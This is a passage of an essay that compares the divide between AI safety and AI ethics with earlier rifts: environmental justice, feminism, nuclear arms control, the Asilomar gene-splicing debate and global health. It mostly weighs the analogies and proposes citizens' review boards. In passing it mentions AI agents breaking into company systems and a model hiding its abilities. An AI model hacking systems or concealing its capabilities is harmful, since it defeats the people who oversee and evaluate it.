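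Francione's dispute with the new welfarists also has close counterparts inside each AI community. Yoshua Bengio urges safety researchers to leave the leading companies, while those who stay hope to win improvements from inside. In AI ethics, some researchers want facial recognition to work equally well on every face. Others agree with Luke Stark, who in 2019 called the technology "the plutonium of AI", and think a more accurate version would still be dangerous.

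As in the animal movement's dispute over cages, the two sides make opposite predictions about the long-run effects of reform, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The animal movement, where Francione and his critics have argued for decades, is therefore a reasonable guide to how long such disputes can last.

### Environmental justice: who sets the agenda?

On 16 March 1990 the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a neighborhood campaign group in Albuquerque, wrote to the "Group of Ten", the largest environmental organizations in the United States. About a hundred people signed the letter, including tribal leaders, clergy, trade unionists and academics. Earlier that year the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project in New Orleans had sent a similar letter. Both groups told the organizations to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and to stay out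 until people of color made up 35–40% of their staff.

The signatories from the Southwest complained that the Group of Ten claimed to represent their interests without being accountable to them. For example, the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a bill for a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral land. Other conservation groups opposed the sheep grazing that a successful Chicano-run business depended on. The signatories also listed companies that gave money to the Group of Ten, including Exxon and Dow Chemical, and argued that nobody accountable to polluters could represent them.

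Richard Moore, who ran the Albuquerque group, told High Country News that he had earlier asked to take part in Earth Day. The organizers replied that his issues, which included contaminated groundwater and uranium mining, weren't relevant.

The two sides had mostly developed separately, as AI safety and AI ethics did. Moore's group had spent the 1980s registering voters and organizing in polluted neighborhoods. The New Orleans group began by campaigning for low-income housing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*.

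Purdy (2016), in *Environmentalism Was Once a Social-Justice Movement*, thinks this overlooks an older shared history. Founders of the Wilderness Society in the 1930s cared about factory workers and cities as well as forests, and the car workers' union helped pay for the first Earth Day in 1970. Purdy says the lawyer- and expert-led environmentalism that Moore attacked took shape only in the 1970s, partly because the Ford Foundation chose to fund such groups.

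If Purdy is right, funders can narrow a field in about ten years, and critics may then mistake that narrowness for a permanent trait. Something similar may have happened in AI safety. Few safety organizations now cover the range of issues in the 2017 Asilomar principles.

This case explains the AI divide better than suffrage or animal protection does. In both rifts, the less powerful side objects that a better-funded group defines the problem for everyone. But the 1990 signatories could speak for particular places, and several led the communities they wrote about, whereas AI ethics researchers are mostly experts whom no community chose.

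Even a community's leaders may not speak for all its members. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club and three other groups from Hopi land for helping to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. Many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

### Feminism: a movement for all women

Most of the women who criticized feminism for serving only some women belonged to the movement. Frances Harper, a Black poet and lecturer, told the founding meeting of the Equal Rights Association in 1866 that white women spoke of rights while she spoke of wrongs. Three years later, when Douglass described the violence against Black people, somebody asked whether all of it was also true of Black women. He said it was, but because they were Black, not because they were women. Tetrault writes that "Black women fall out of this equation". In 1896 Black women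 founded a national association of their own, though many kept working with the white-led groups.

The scholar and activist Angela Davis attributes Stanton's position to a factual mistake. Stanton and her allies thought emancipation had already made Black people the equals of white women, so they expected the vote to put Black men above them. Abby Kelley Foster, a white abolitionist, saw that former slaves were still poor and in danger, and asked whether anyone with a sense of justice could make them wait.

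A century later, Black feminists found the same fault in the women's liberation movement. bell hooks argued in 1984 that Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique*, the bestseller about bored suburban housewives, had treated the problems of well-off white women as those of all women. Friedan wanted housewives to take up careers but, hooks pointed out, hadn't asked who would then look after their homes and children.

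The difference sometimes affected what campaigners asked for. In New York in the 1970s, Puerto Rican and Black activists wanted a compulsory waiting period before sterilization, because doctors had pushed poor women into the operation. Some mostly white abortion-rights groups opposed the wait as a limit on women's choices. Both sides believed women should control their own bodies, but the opponents were thinking of women whom doctors refused to sterilize, and the activists of women whom doctors had sterilized without real consent.

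The comparison with feminism is most useful to the AI debate for assigning blame, which depends on what people knew and what else they could have done. White suffrage leaders who claimed to speak for all women couldn't plead ignorance, because Harper and others had told them what they were leaving out. By that standard, a group that claims to protect humanity deserves blame if people it claims to protect tell it what it has missed and it carries on unchanged, but not merely for being small or unrepresentative when it starts.

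The case is a poor guide to how the AI rift will develop, though, because hooks wanted to improve feminism, while few AI ethics researchers want to improve the AI safety movement.

### Does AI safety speak for everyone?

Ethics researchers have long accused AI safety researchers of speaking for humanity from a narrow base, and Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tries to measure how narrow that base is. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro start from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as the whole of humanity. They suspect that AI safety researchers do the same when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias.

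Language models screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 2,182 on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers for the first time.

| Share of papers that | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
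| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The zero is less damning than it looks, because the study's rules count a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. Nearly all research on race was therefore bound to be classed as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also checked authors' vocabulary, which the models recorded separately. Of 254 papers with race as a main topic, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

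Few ethics papers name Black communities either, and someone who studies how a neural network stores facts has no reason to name any community. Still, if safety researchers had named Black communities as often as ethics researchers do, about 40 safety papers would have named them.

Better evidence comes from safety research on chatbots that people already use. The study found 91 safety papers that evaluate harmful or untrustworthy output, a category that expressly includes biased output, and race was at most an incidental topic in any of them. Other researchers, who presented their findings as ethics rather than safety, have found that the toxic-language filters developers install to protect users work badly for speakers of African American English. As with the waiting period for sterilization, a rule that suits the people its designers had in mind can hurt others, and the designers won't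 learn of the harm unless they ask the people affected.

Silva and Oduro find the same gap in the safety frameworks where AI companies state when they would hold back a model. Most set thresholds for hacking, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Few set one for discrimination, and the two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's and Cohere's. Company staff write these frameworks without consulting the public, much as the Earth Day organizers decided for themselves that uranium mining wasn't an environmental issue.

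Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to the roots in eugenics that Gebru and Torres ascribe to the AI safety movement. Their counts can't support that explanation, because a field full of computer scientists who like automated tests would produce much the same figures whatever its origins.

### "Once we're all extinct"

Safety advocates answer the charge of narrowness by saying that extinction would spare no group. When *Democracy Now!* asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this as evidence of the attitude they criticize. They also quote Hinton on bias and, like Gebru and Torres, cut his remark short.

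The reply is somewhat persuasive. If a few astronomers saw an asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would ask whether they were representative of humanity. Black people have as much to lose from extinction as anyone else, and nobody needs to consult them to know that they would rather live.

Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it. Slavery and colonialism destroyed whole peoples, and Silva and Oduro are right that a definition limited to threats to the entire species excludes such losses, however many people die. But a safety researcher could agree that slavery was a catastrophe and still think that extinction would be worse for everyone, including the descendants of slaves.

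A better answer is that people who share a danger may not share the burden of preventing it. Paul Ruffins, a Black environmentalist who wrote about the letters of 1990, gives the example of toxic waste. After the first Earth Day, Americans demanded safer disposal, which was in everyone's interest, but the new government-approved dumps went mainly to poor Black areas of the Deep South, and some waste went to Africa. Stopping a dangerous AI system would involve many more choices of this kind than stopping an asteroid, such as who may use powerful models, whose computing the authorities monitor, and which countries have to do without.

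Tegmark's reply also works only if extinction happens. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving those years. If it does survive, the wrongful arrests police made in the meantime will have mattered a great deal.

Pointing to extinction is also an odd defense of most published safety research. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave as intended make up 72% of the safety papers in the study, while scheming, control, biological risk and dangerous capabilities together make up 1.3%. Those figures understate the work on catastrophe, because many people who study interpretability hope it will help prevent one. But a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives offensive answers can't use the risk of extinction as an excuse for neglecting Black users.

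The signatories of the 1990 letter never doubted that pollution was harmful, and wrote that they had known about it long before the Group of Ten told them. Their complaint was about who decided what to do. The environmental and feminist cases therefore support AI ethics researchers who want a say in how governments and companies deal with catastrophic risk, but not those who say there is no such risk.

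### What the letters of 1990 changed

Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club when the Albuquerque letter arrived, first felt "irritation and resentment". But he had already been trying to persuade a reluctant board to help communities of color fight toxic dumps, and he realized the letter would help his case. In 1991 he went to a conference of 650 environmental activists, nearly all of them people of color. He and the director of another large group sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to reply.

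The Sierra Club hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992. By 2010 it had 12, and the program's budget was about $1 million a year, a little over 1% of the club's revenue in 2008. The club's members and leaders were still mostly white. According to the program's director, no other large group had a substantial staff for this work.

When High Country News asked the organizations about the letter twenty years later, most praised it. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund objected that his group had never claimed to speak for communities and already worked well with them.

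If AI safety organizations respond in the same way, they will probably adopt the language of fairness quickly and then spend a small part of their budgets on it. This is more plausible than a merger or open conflict, but it depends on having insiders like Fischer. AI safety does have a few, including Bengio.

Hiring was only part of what the critics wanted. Michael Leon Guerrero, in *Letter of intent*, says environmentalists misread the letters as a request to join the environmental movement. In his view, the signatories wanted the big groups to join a broader struggle for economic and social justice. Ruffins recommended that the large groups hire more people of color and fund groups they didn't control. The second recommendation seems safer for AI. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety "on safety's existing terms",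 and funding independent work would avoid that.

Critics of the Sierra Club say that broadening its agenda ruined it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* summarizes a November 2025 *New York Times* report that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. An AI safety organization that fears losing its focus might take this as a warning.

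Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, disagrees. He sits on the club's board, so he has a reason to defend it, but he is also a scholar of social movements. He blames the pandemic, which kept volunteers from meeting, and a second Trump term that left supporters exhausted. He says the club never stopped campaigning on climate, and that the reporters confused its internal disputes over pay and complaints with its public work. He also mentions a 1960s board member who thought pesticides were a distraction from wilderness. Neither explanation is secure, because both rest on a single organization.

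Sometimes one measure serves the aims of both sides. Some climate activists now say that campaigners should talk about people instead of polar bears. The Sierra Club's *Some Climate Activists Say We Should Worry Only About People* cites as a counterexample the campaign against drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, where a ban served both the conservationists who want to protect the caribou and the Gwich'in people who depend on them. The closest equivalent in AI may be a rule that lets outsiders inspect unreleased models, since auditors of bias and testers of dangerous capabilities would both need that access.

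In 1992 Fischer invited people of color to carry out a "friendly takeover" of the Sierra Club. The club's members elect its board, so enough newcomers could in principle change its agenda by joining and voting. Nobody can take over AI safety that way. Critics who want to change its priorities have to persuade the AI companies and a few large donors, or find the money to set up their own institutions.

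## Which rifts among scientists and policy experts come closest?

Scientists and policy experts have also had lasting disputes in fields where, as in AI, nobody can settle the matter by joining an organization and voting. Three of these disputes resemble the AI rift more closely than the splits in the suffrage and animal protection movements do. From the late 1950s, arms-control experts tried to make nuclear war less likely, while disarmament campaigners wanted to eliminate the weapons. In the 1970s, molecular biologists and their critics argued over who should judge whether gene splicing was safe. People who prepare for the next pandemic have long competed with people who treat the diseases that kill the poor today.

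| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Gene splicing | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Partly, among the atomic scientists of 1945 | One discipline, molecular biology | Mostly separate, but now under the same agencies |
| Who takes part | Strategists and officials on one side, campaigners and many scientists on the other | Researchers, later city councils and residents | Health officials and security planners on one side, doctors and charities on the other |
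| What is disputed | Whether to manage the weapons or abolish them | Who judges the hazard, and which questions count | Whose diseases come first |
| Timing and proof of harm | Fallout present and measurable, war in the future | In the future and unproven | Present for one side, future but with many precedents for the other |
| Money and jobs | Defense money for many experts, supporters' money for campaigners | Government grants, later biotechnology companies | Governments and foundations, often the same ones |
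| Shared opponent | Those who wanted no limits on weapons | None | None, but both need the same donors |

### Managing the bomb or getting rid of it

Arms control became a profession around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin said it should aim to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. None of these aims necessarily requires fewer weapons. If each side has enough missiles hidden in submarines to strike back after a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking first, so a country might make war less likely by building more missiles that could survive an attack. Campaigners who thought the weapons themselves were evil saw this as accepting the bomb. It didn't help that the defense establishment paid many of the experts. Schelling had spent a year at the RAND Corporation,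 which relied largely on Air Force contracts, and Halperin later worked in the Pentagon.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treats the American arms-control experts as an epistemic community made up of several factions that had common ground against their rivals. Adler also suggests that governments listened to them because no leader had lived through a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. One of those theories was that missile defenses could make war more likely, because a country that felt safe behind them might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses.

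AI safety researchers also theorize about an event that nobody has seen, and some people in the field have noticed the resemblance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, describes Adler's scientists and strategists as similar in many ways to effective altruists. The two cases differ in who owns the technology. Governments owned the bombs, so an expert could change the policy by persuading the president. A safety researcher who persuades a president today still needs several companies to comply, or a legislature to make them.

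Experts depend on political conditions even when governments support them. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on the scientists and strategists behind US-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, notes that many of the programs eventually faltered and that people have usually blamed high-level politics.

The rift between arms control experts and disarmament campaigners never closed. Officials could use arms control without giving up their weapons, so the experts got government posts and didn't need the campaigners. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which President Kennedy created in 1961, worked mostly on arms control. Something similar happens in AI when a company hires people to make its next model safer and ignores those who don't want the model built at all.

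But that is a quarrel within AI safety. Schelling corresponds to a safety researcher at Anthropic, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give up its bombs, corresponds to PauseAI. AI ethics has no obvious place in the comparison, because neither the strategists nor the marchers thought that nuclear war was a fantasy.

### The campaign against nuclear tests

The nuclear case is more useful for a slightly earlier period, when people worried about present harm and people worried about a future catastrophe worked toward the same goal.

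On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. Tests also spread strontium-90 around the world, which passed from grass to cows' milk to children's bones. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected tens of thousands of baby teeth to measure it. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

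Parents could support a ban on nuclear tests because fallout contaminated milk, and people who feared nuclear war could support it because governments develop new weapons by testing them. Neither group had to accept the other's reasons, since the same explosions caused both problems. Some arms-control experts also supported the ban because they hoped it would stop more countries from getting the bomb.

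Negotiators got stuck on underground tests. A small one could look like an earthquake on instruments, and the Soviet Union wouldn't allow as many inspections as the Americans wanted. After the Cuban missile crisis the two governments settled for a partial ban. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them a vigorous program of underground testing.

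After the treaty, fallout declined and the campaign weakened. Many American activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War, and CND's marches shrank. The half of the alliance that worried about fallout had won what it wanted, but the arms race that the other half opposed continued. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty, nearly all of them underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled before it peaked in 1986. Governments didn't agree on a ban on all tests until 1996.

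The public became involved again in the early 1980s through the nuclear freeze campaign. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed the freeze, so an expert and a mass movement could still work together when the demand was simple enough. Organizers of the 2026 walkout against AI borrowed the freeze campaign's slogan.

Few AI harms share a single cause in this way. Data centers are the closest match, because the same buildings strain local water and power supplies and train the models that safety researchers fear. Judging by the test-ban campaign, an alliance over data centers is possible, but the companies could break it up by paying for quieter cooling and cleaner power. Most of the neighbors would then leave, and the people worried about superintelligence would have only a small movement to oppose a faster-moving industry.

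### Asilomar: researchers judge their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes from a monkey virus with bacterial genes. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and Berg also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off that part of the experiment, as Fredrickson (1991) describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during much of the controversy that followed.

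*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In July 1974, after others had shown how easy this was, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing the most worrying experiments. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone complied, though many resented it.

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to start again. NIH paid for most of it, and Berg chose the guests. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told them that if they couldn't agree there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might sue them after an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. The organizers worked through the night on a statement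 that matched each kind of experiment to a level of precaution, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and called for weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Four or five people voted against it the next day. A day later a new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for government-funded laboratories.

The organizers deliberately left the ethics and law of genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and Singer explain that there was too little time and that the applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". Critics of AI safety now call the risk of extinction speculative, but in 1975 the people worried about a catastrophic accident used the word to set aside social questions. Those were the questions that lasted, as later disputes over gene patents, modified crops and embryo editing showed, so whether a problem seems speculative is evidently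 a poor guide to whether it will matter.

The organizers also had a more self-interested motive. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that scientists feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

On the third morning of the Asilomar conference, participants received *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues. It came from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of protest against the Vietnam War. The group doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and it wanted the pause in research to continue until the public had a say. The signatories were insiders, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. According to Fredrickson, the conference never formally discussed the letter.

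This makes the common origin much stronger than in AI. Berg and Beckwith could read each other's papers and agreed that the hazard was worth taking seriously. They disagreed about who should deal with it, and many AI ethics researchers similarly object to company staff writing their own safety frameworks. But Beckwith's side was the more alarmed, whereas in AI the people who most want public control over researchers often find the alarm exaggerated.

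### Cambridge decides for itself

The critics got their public debate the following year. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the second most hazardous class of experiments, and members of Science for the People told the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, that its exhaust would blow towards a daycare center. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long baited Harvard, held two packed hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complains that the halt didn't cover experiments already under way and that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers for both sides.

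The council also appointed a review board of residents with no research scientists on it. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) lists clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighborhood leaders among its members. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Some of their neighbors were terrified. One local committee wrote that a nuclear accident would at least be quick, whereas death from a DNA accident might be "lingering and painful".

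In January 1977 the board unanimously decided to let the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Its members noted that, as outsiders, they had never worried about the universities losing grants or staff. Scientists were less pleased, and David Baltimore complained to his university that the city forbade work that NIH allowed.

Experience helped end the quarrel. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by 1995 Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

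Commercial interests settled the rest of the dispute. Scheffler shows that biotechnology companies came to prefer local rules, though they said in public that they hated them. When Biogen chose a site in 1980, one of its executives recommended Cambridge because "the battle" had already taken place there. The city had by then repealed its ordinance by accident, and Biogen negotiated with officials to bring it back. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. Some 200 residents came to question the scientists, and the aldermen refused a permit. After more trouble in Boston, the company moved to Cambridge too.

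Cambridge had been losing factories for decades, and biotech companies offered jobs and taxes. In 1982 nobody came to object when Biogen asked to expand. That year Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you," but said not to worry because he wanted the company in the city. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and bankers were used to asking for proof that a company had been through the city's review. Most of the original critics had moved on to cloning and genetic screening.

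The first of these two causes is mostly missing in AI. The bacteria of 1985 were not much more dangerous than those of 1975, so each experiment that went without incident was some evidence that the next one would too. A clean record for one AI model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor, and the record hasn't been clean since the break-ins of 2026. The second cause may well apply to AI. A town that has lost its factories has the same reasons to welcome a data center as Cambridge had to welcome Biogen, and AI companies may come to prefer stable rules to lax ones. But a city can only inspect buildings, so it has little power over a model that people use everywhere.

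### Was Asilomar a success?

The historian Luis Campos organized a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on Asilomar in 2025. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he says that people remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, or an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relation between science and democracy, is closest to the third. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he thinks the lasting legacy of Asilomar is the habit of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. He grants that this habit wins public acquiescence and protects scientists' freedom in the short run, but he argues that it has bred distrust in the long run. He had set out the reasons with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology. They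 argued that scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best and then, when other people raise something else, take it as a sign that the public doesn't understand.

Jasanoff and her colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar worried about organisms escaping from a laboratory and didn't consider what would happen when companies planted them in fields. Protesters later destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted the food, and some governments restricted imports. Jasanoff's group sees these reactions as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had left out.

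Berg and Singer, by contrast, think scientists benefited from being open about the danger, because Congress passed no restrictive law and NIH could loosen its rules as knowledge grew. They blame the resistance to modified food on "widespread scientific illiteracy", and Hurlbut complains about exactly this kind of blame.

Hurlbut's account of how experts narrow a question is convincing, but his claim about distrust is harder to test. Americans protested modified crops much less than Europeans did, even though Asilomar was mainly American, so other things must have mattered. Cambridge is some evidence for Hurlbut, since opposition faded where outsiders had a real decision to make, though the tax revenue may have mattered as much.

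AI safety advocates have used Asilomar as a model. Katja Grace wrote a study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held the meeting that produced its AI principles at the same conference center. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute repeated the faults of the 1975 meeting by inviting selected experts, leaving out the public and letting the industry shape its own oversight. They also think it used the 2017 meeting to promote longtermism. Their criticism is a little unfair to the principles, which covered privacy and shared benefits, the kind of subject Berg had set aside.

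The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter differs from the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in who was asked to stop, which probably matters more. Berg's group promised to stop their own experiments, but most people who signed the pause letter were not training advanced models and were asking others to stop.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) draws the same distinction between the 1975 meeting and its fiftieth anniversary, when about 300 participants produced 27 "entreaties". Each needed support from only 10% of the participants, and none was binding. A government agency can turn a promise into a rule, as NIH did, but a request gives it nothing to enforce. The 2023 signatories asked governments to step in if the companies refused, but no government controlled the companies' funding as NIH controlled the biologists'.

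At another anniversary meeting, in 2000, the attendees, who included many of Asilomar's original organizers, agreed that the 1975 approach no longer suited their field. Blue and Hogan report that one reason was the conflicts of interest that commerce had brought into genetics. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, but most participants still relied on public grants. The AI researchers who met in 2017 had commercial conflicts of interest from the start.

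### Two regimes of global health

In a 2010 article, "Two Regimes of Global Health", the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff described two groups that do different work under the name "global health". One pursues *global health security*, watching for future epidemics and preparing to contain them. The other practices *humanitarian biomedicine*, getting treatment to people who already have diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, mostly in poor countries.

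Kennedy (2023), in *Global health governance responds to COVID-19*, describes the first regime as an effort to contain threats to wealthy states. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) similarly notes that "security" in this setting usually refers to nations and their economies rather than to individuals. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, many experts called for more spending on security.

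Of all the rifts among experts, this one looks most like the AI rift. Each side has its own training, journals and idea of what counts as an emergency. One side focuses on people dying now, and the other on a disaster that could kill far more. Both seek money from the same governments and foundations, but the side concerned with future danger has an easier time interesting powerful people, because the rich can imagine themselves as victims.

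Yet officials often talk as if global health were a single field. In Humanity's *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, Lakoff attributes this to the term itself, which sounds virtuous and unpolitical and so attracts support from many quarters. A shared label is therefore useful even if the people under it disagree. Calling all work on AI harm "AI safety", as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, might bring the same benefit, but it would also let a government fund only one side of the field and take credit for supporting both.

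The two health regimes have also clashed openly. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories. Rich countries wanted the samples for early warning of a pandemic, but Indonesian officials objected that drug companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed that countries would keep sharing flu viruses, and that manufacturers who used them would help pay for the system and make some of their products or know-how available to poorer countries.

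The bargain was possible because each side had something the other needed. AI ethics researchers have little that safety researchers need. People who label training data in Kenya or the Philippines might have some leverage over AI companies if they organized, but they would be bargaining with the companies, not with safety researchers.

The health rift has not become a schism because people fighting present diseases and people preparing for feared disasters often need the same laboratories and health workers. When a traveler brought Ebola to Lagos in 2014, Nigeria used staff and an emergency center from its polio campaign to trace his contacts, and it stopped the outbreak within about three months.

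This overlap is weaker in AI. An incident-reporting system would be useful whether an AI system had denied someone welfare benefits or hacked a company. But the skills differ more, and few people who can audit a welfare office's software could also find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

### What Covid-19 did to the argument

In 2020 the security experts' warnings of a pandemic came true. Nothing like this has happened in AI, so the pandemic is the best available evidence of what happens to such a rift when the catastrophe one side feared occurs.

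The security experts had been right that a pandemic would come, but they were poor judges of which countries were ready for it. A 2019 index of preparedness ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both had more Covid deaths per head than most rich countries. The humanitarians had been right that poor countries would have to wait for vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half. Fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose by then.

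The pandemic also made the older diseases worse. Clinics closed or switched to Covid-19, and new tuberculosis diagnoses fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. Deaths from tuberculosis and malaria rose. Anyone who cared only about present disease in poor countries would have had good reason, in hindsight, to spend more on preventing the pandemic.

Despite all this, the two sides resumed their old argument in the negotiations for a pandemic treaty. Poor countries again wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples. WHO's members adopted an agreement in May 2025 but left the terms of that exchange to an annex because they couldn't settle them in time.

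If an AI system caused a disaster large enough to convince Emily Bender that loss of control was real, the factual dispute would end, but people would still disagree about whom to protect first. That disagreement might get worse, because they would then be competing for tangible resources, such as working safeguards or secure computers.

Donor funding for global health surged during the pandemic and then fell sharply. When the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, it cut programs against malaria and tuberculosis as well as programs to detect outbreaks. In terms of Häggström's model of attention, the total grew and then shrank, and both sides rose and fell together. AI safety and AI ethics mostly have different donors, so they are less likely to lose funding at the same time, and each has less reason to defend the other's budget.

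### What each case is good for

All three cases differ from AI in ways that limit their use as analogies. First, public money dominated them, at least early on. The Pentagon, NIH and health ministries had their own biases, but voters and legislators could influence their budgets. AI companies raise their own money. The only parallel in these histories is the growth of commercial genetics, which biologists thought had made their model obsolete.

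These technologies also developed more slowly than AI. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the test-ban treaty. Gene splicing was regulated quickly, but insulin, the first drug made with it, went on sale only in 1982. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than anyone had expected, which gave regulators time to adjust. Just over three years after the pause letter, AI agents were breaking into companies' systems. People probably change their minds about their rivals no faster than they did in 1963, so AI may advance faster than the two camps can reconcile.

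Everyone accepted that nuclear weapons and pandemics could kill millions. Only the hazard of recombinant DNA was in doubt, and the sceptics turned out to be right. An AI ethics researcher could fairly cite this as a case of experts frightening the public needlessly, but it is one case, and people remember it partly because it ended well.

Of the three analogies, global health best explains the rift. It has two professional communities with separate habits, which disagree over whether to prioritize present or future victims and compete for outside funding. But neither community believes the other's problem is imaginary, so the analogy probably understates the hostility in AI. Asilomar comes second because it explains why people resent researchers who judge their own work. Arms control is a distant third because it mostly explains the quarrel within AI safety.

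Global health is also the best guide to the future of the AI divide, though only slightly. Its two sides have coexisted for decades without merging because each has its own experts and constituency, which is also true in AI. The test-ban campaign is the second-best guide and supports a narrower forecast, that an alliance between the two kinds of concern will last about as long as the visible harm does. The recombinant DNA dispute is the least reliable guide because it faded when the danger failed to appear.

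As sources of recommendations, these cases rank in nearly the reverse order. The bargain over flu samples depended on each side having something to trade, and AI safety and AI ethics mostly don't. The test ban is a model for measures that both reduce a present harm and slow a dangerous development, but such measures are rare in AI. The most promising precedent is the Cambridge review board, because it worked while experts still disagreed about whether there was any danger. Its members had to decide whether to allow certain work in their city, and under what conditions, but not which camp was right about the science in general.

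The board's job was easier than an AI equivalent would be, since it dealt with a few laboratories and two universities that wanted to stay on good terms with the city. It also heard evidence for about half a year, which is a long time in AI. But a citizens' board on AI could rule on something equally specific, such as whether a government department should use a given system, or what a company must show before it builds a data center. Pull the Plug already wants citizens' assemblies with legal force. If governments set them up, the members should choose their own witnesses, given the complaint Science for the People made in 1976.
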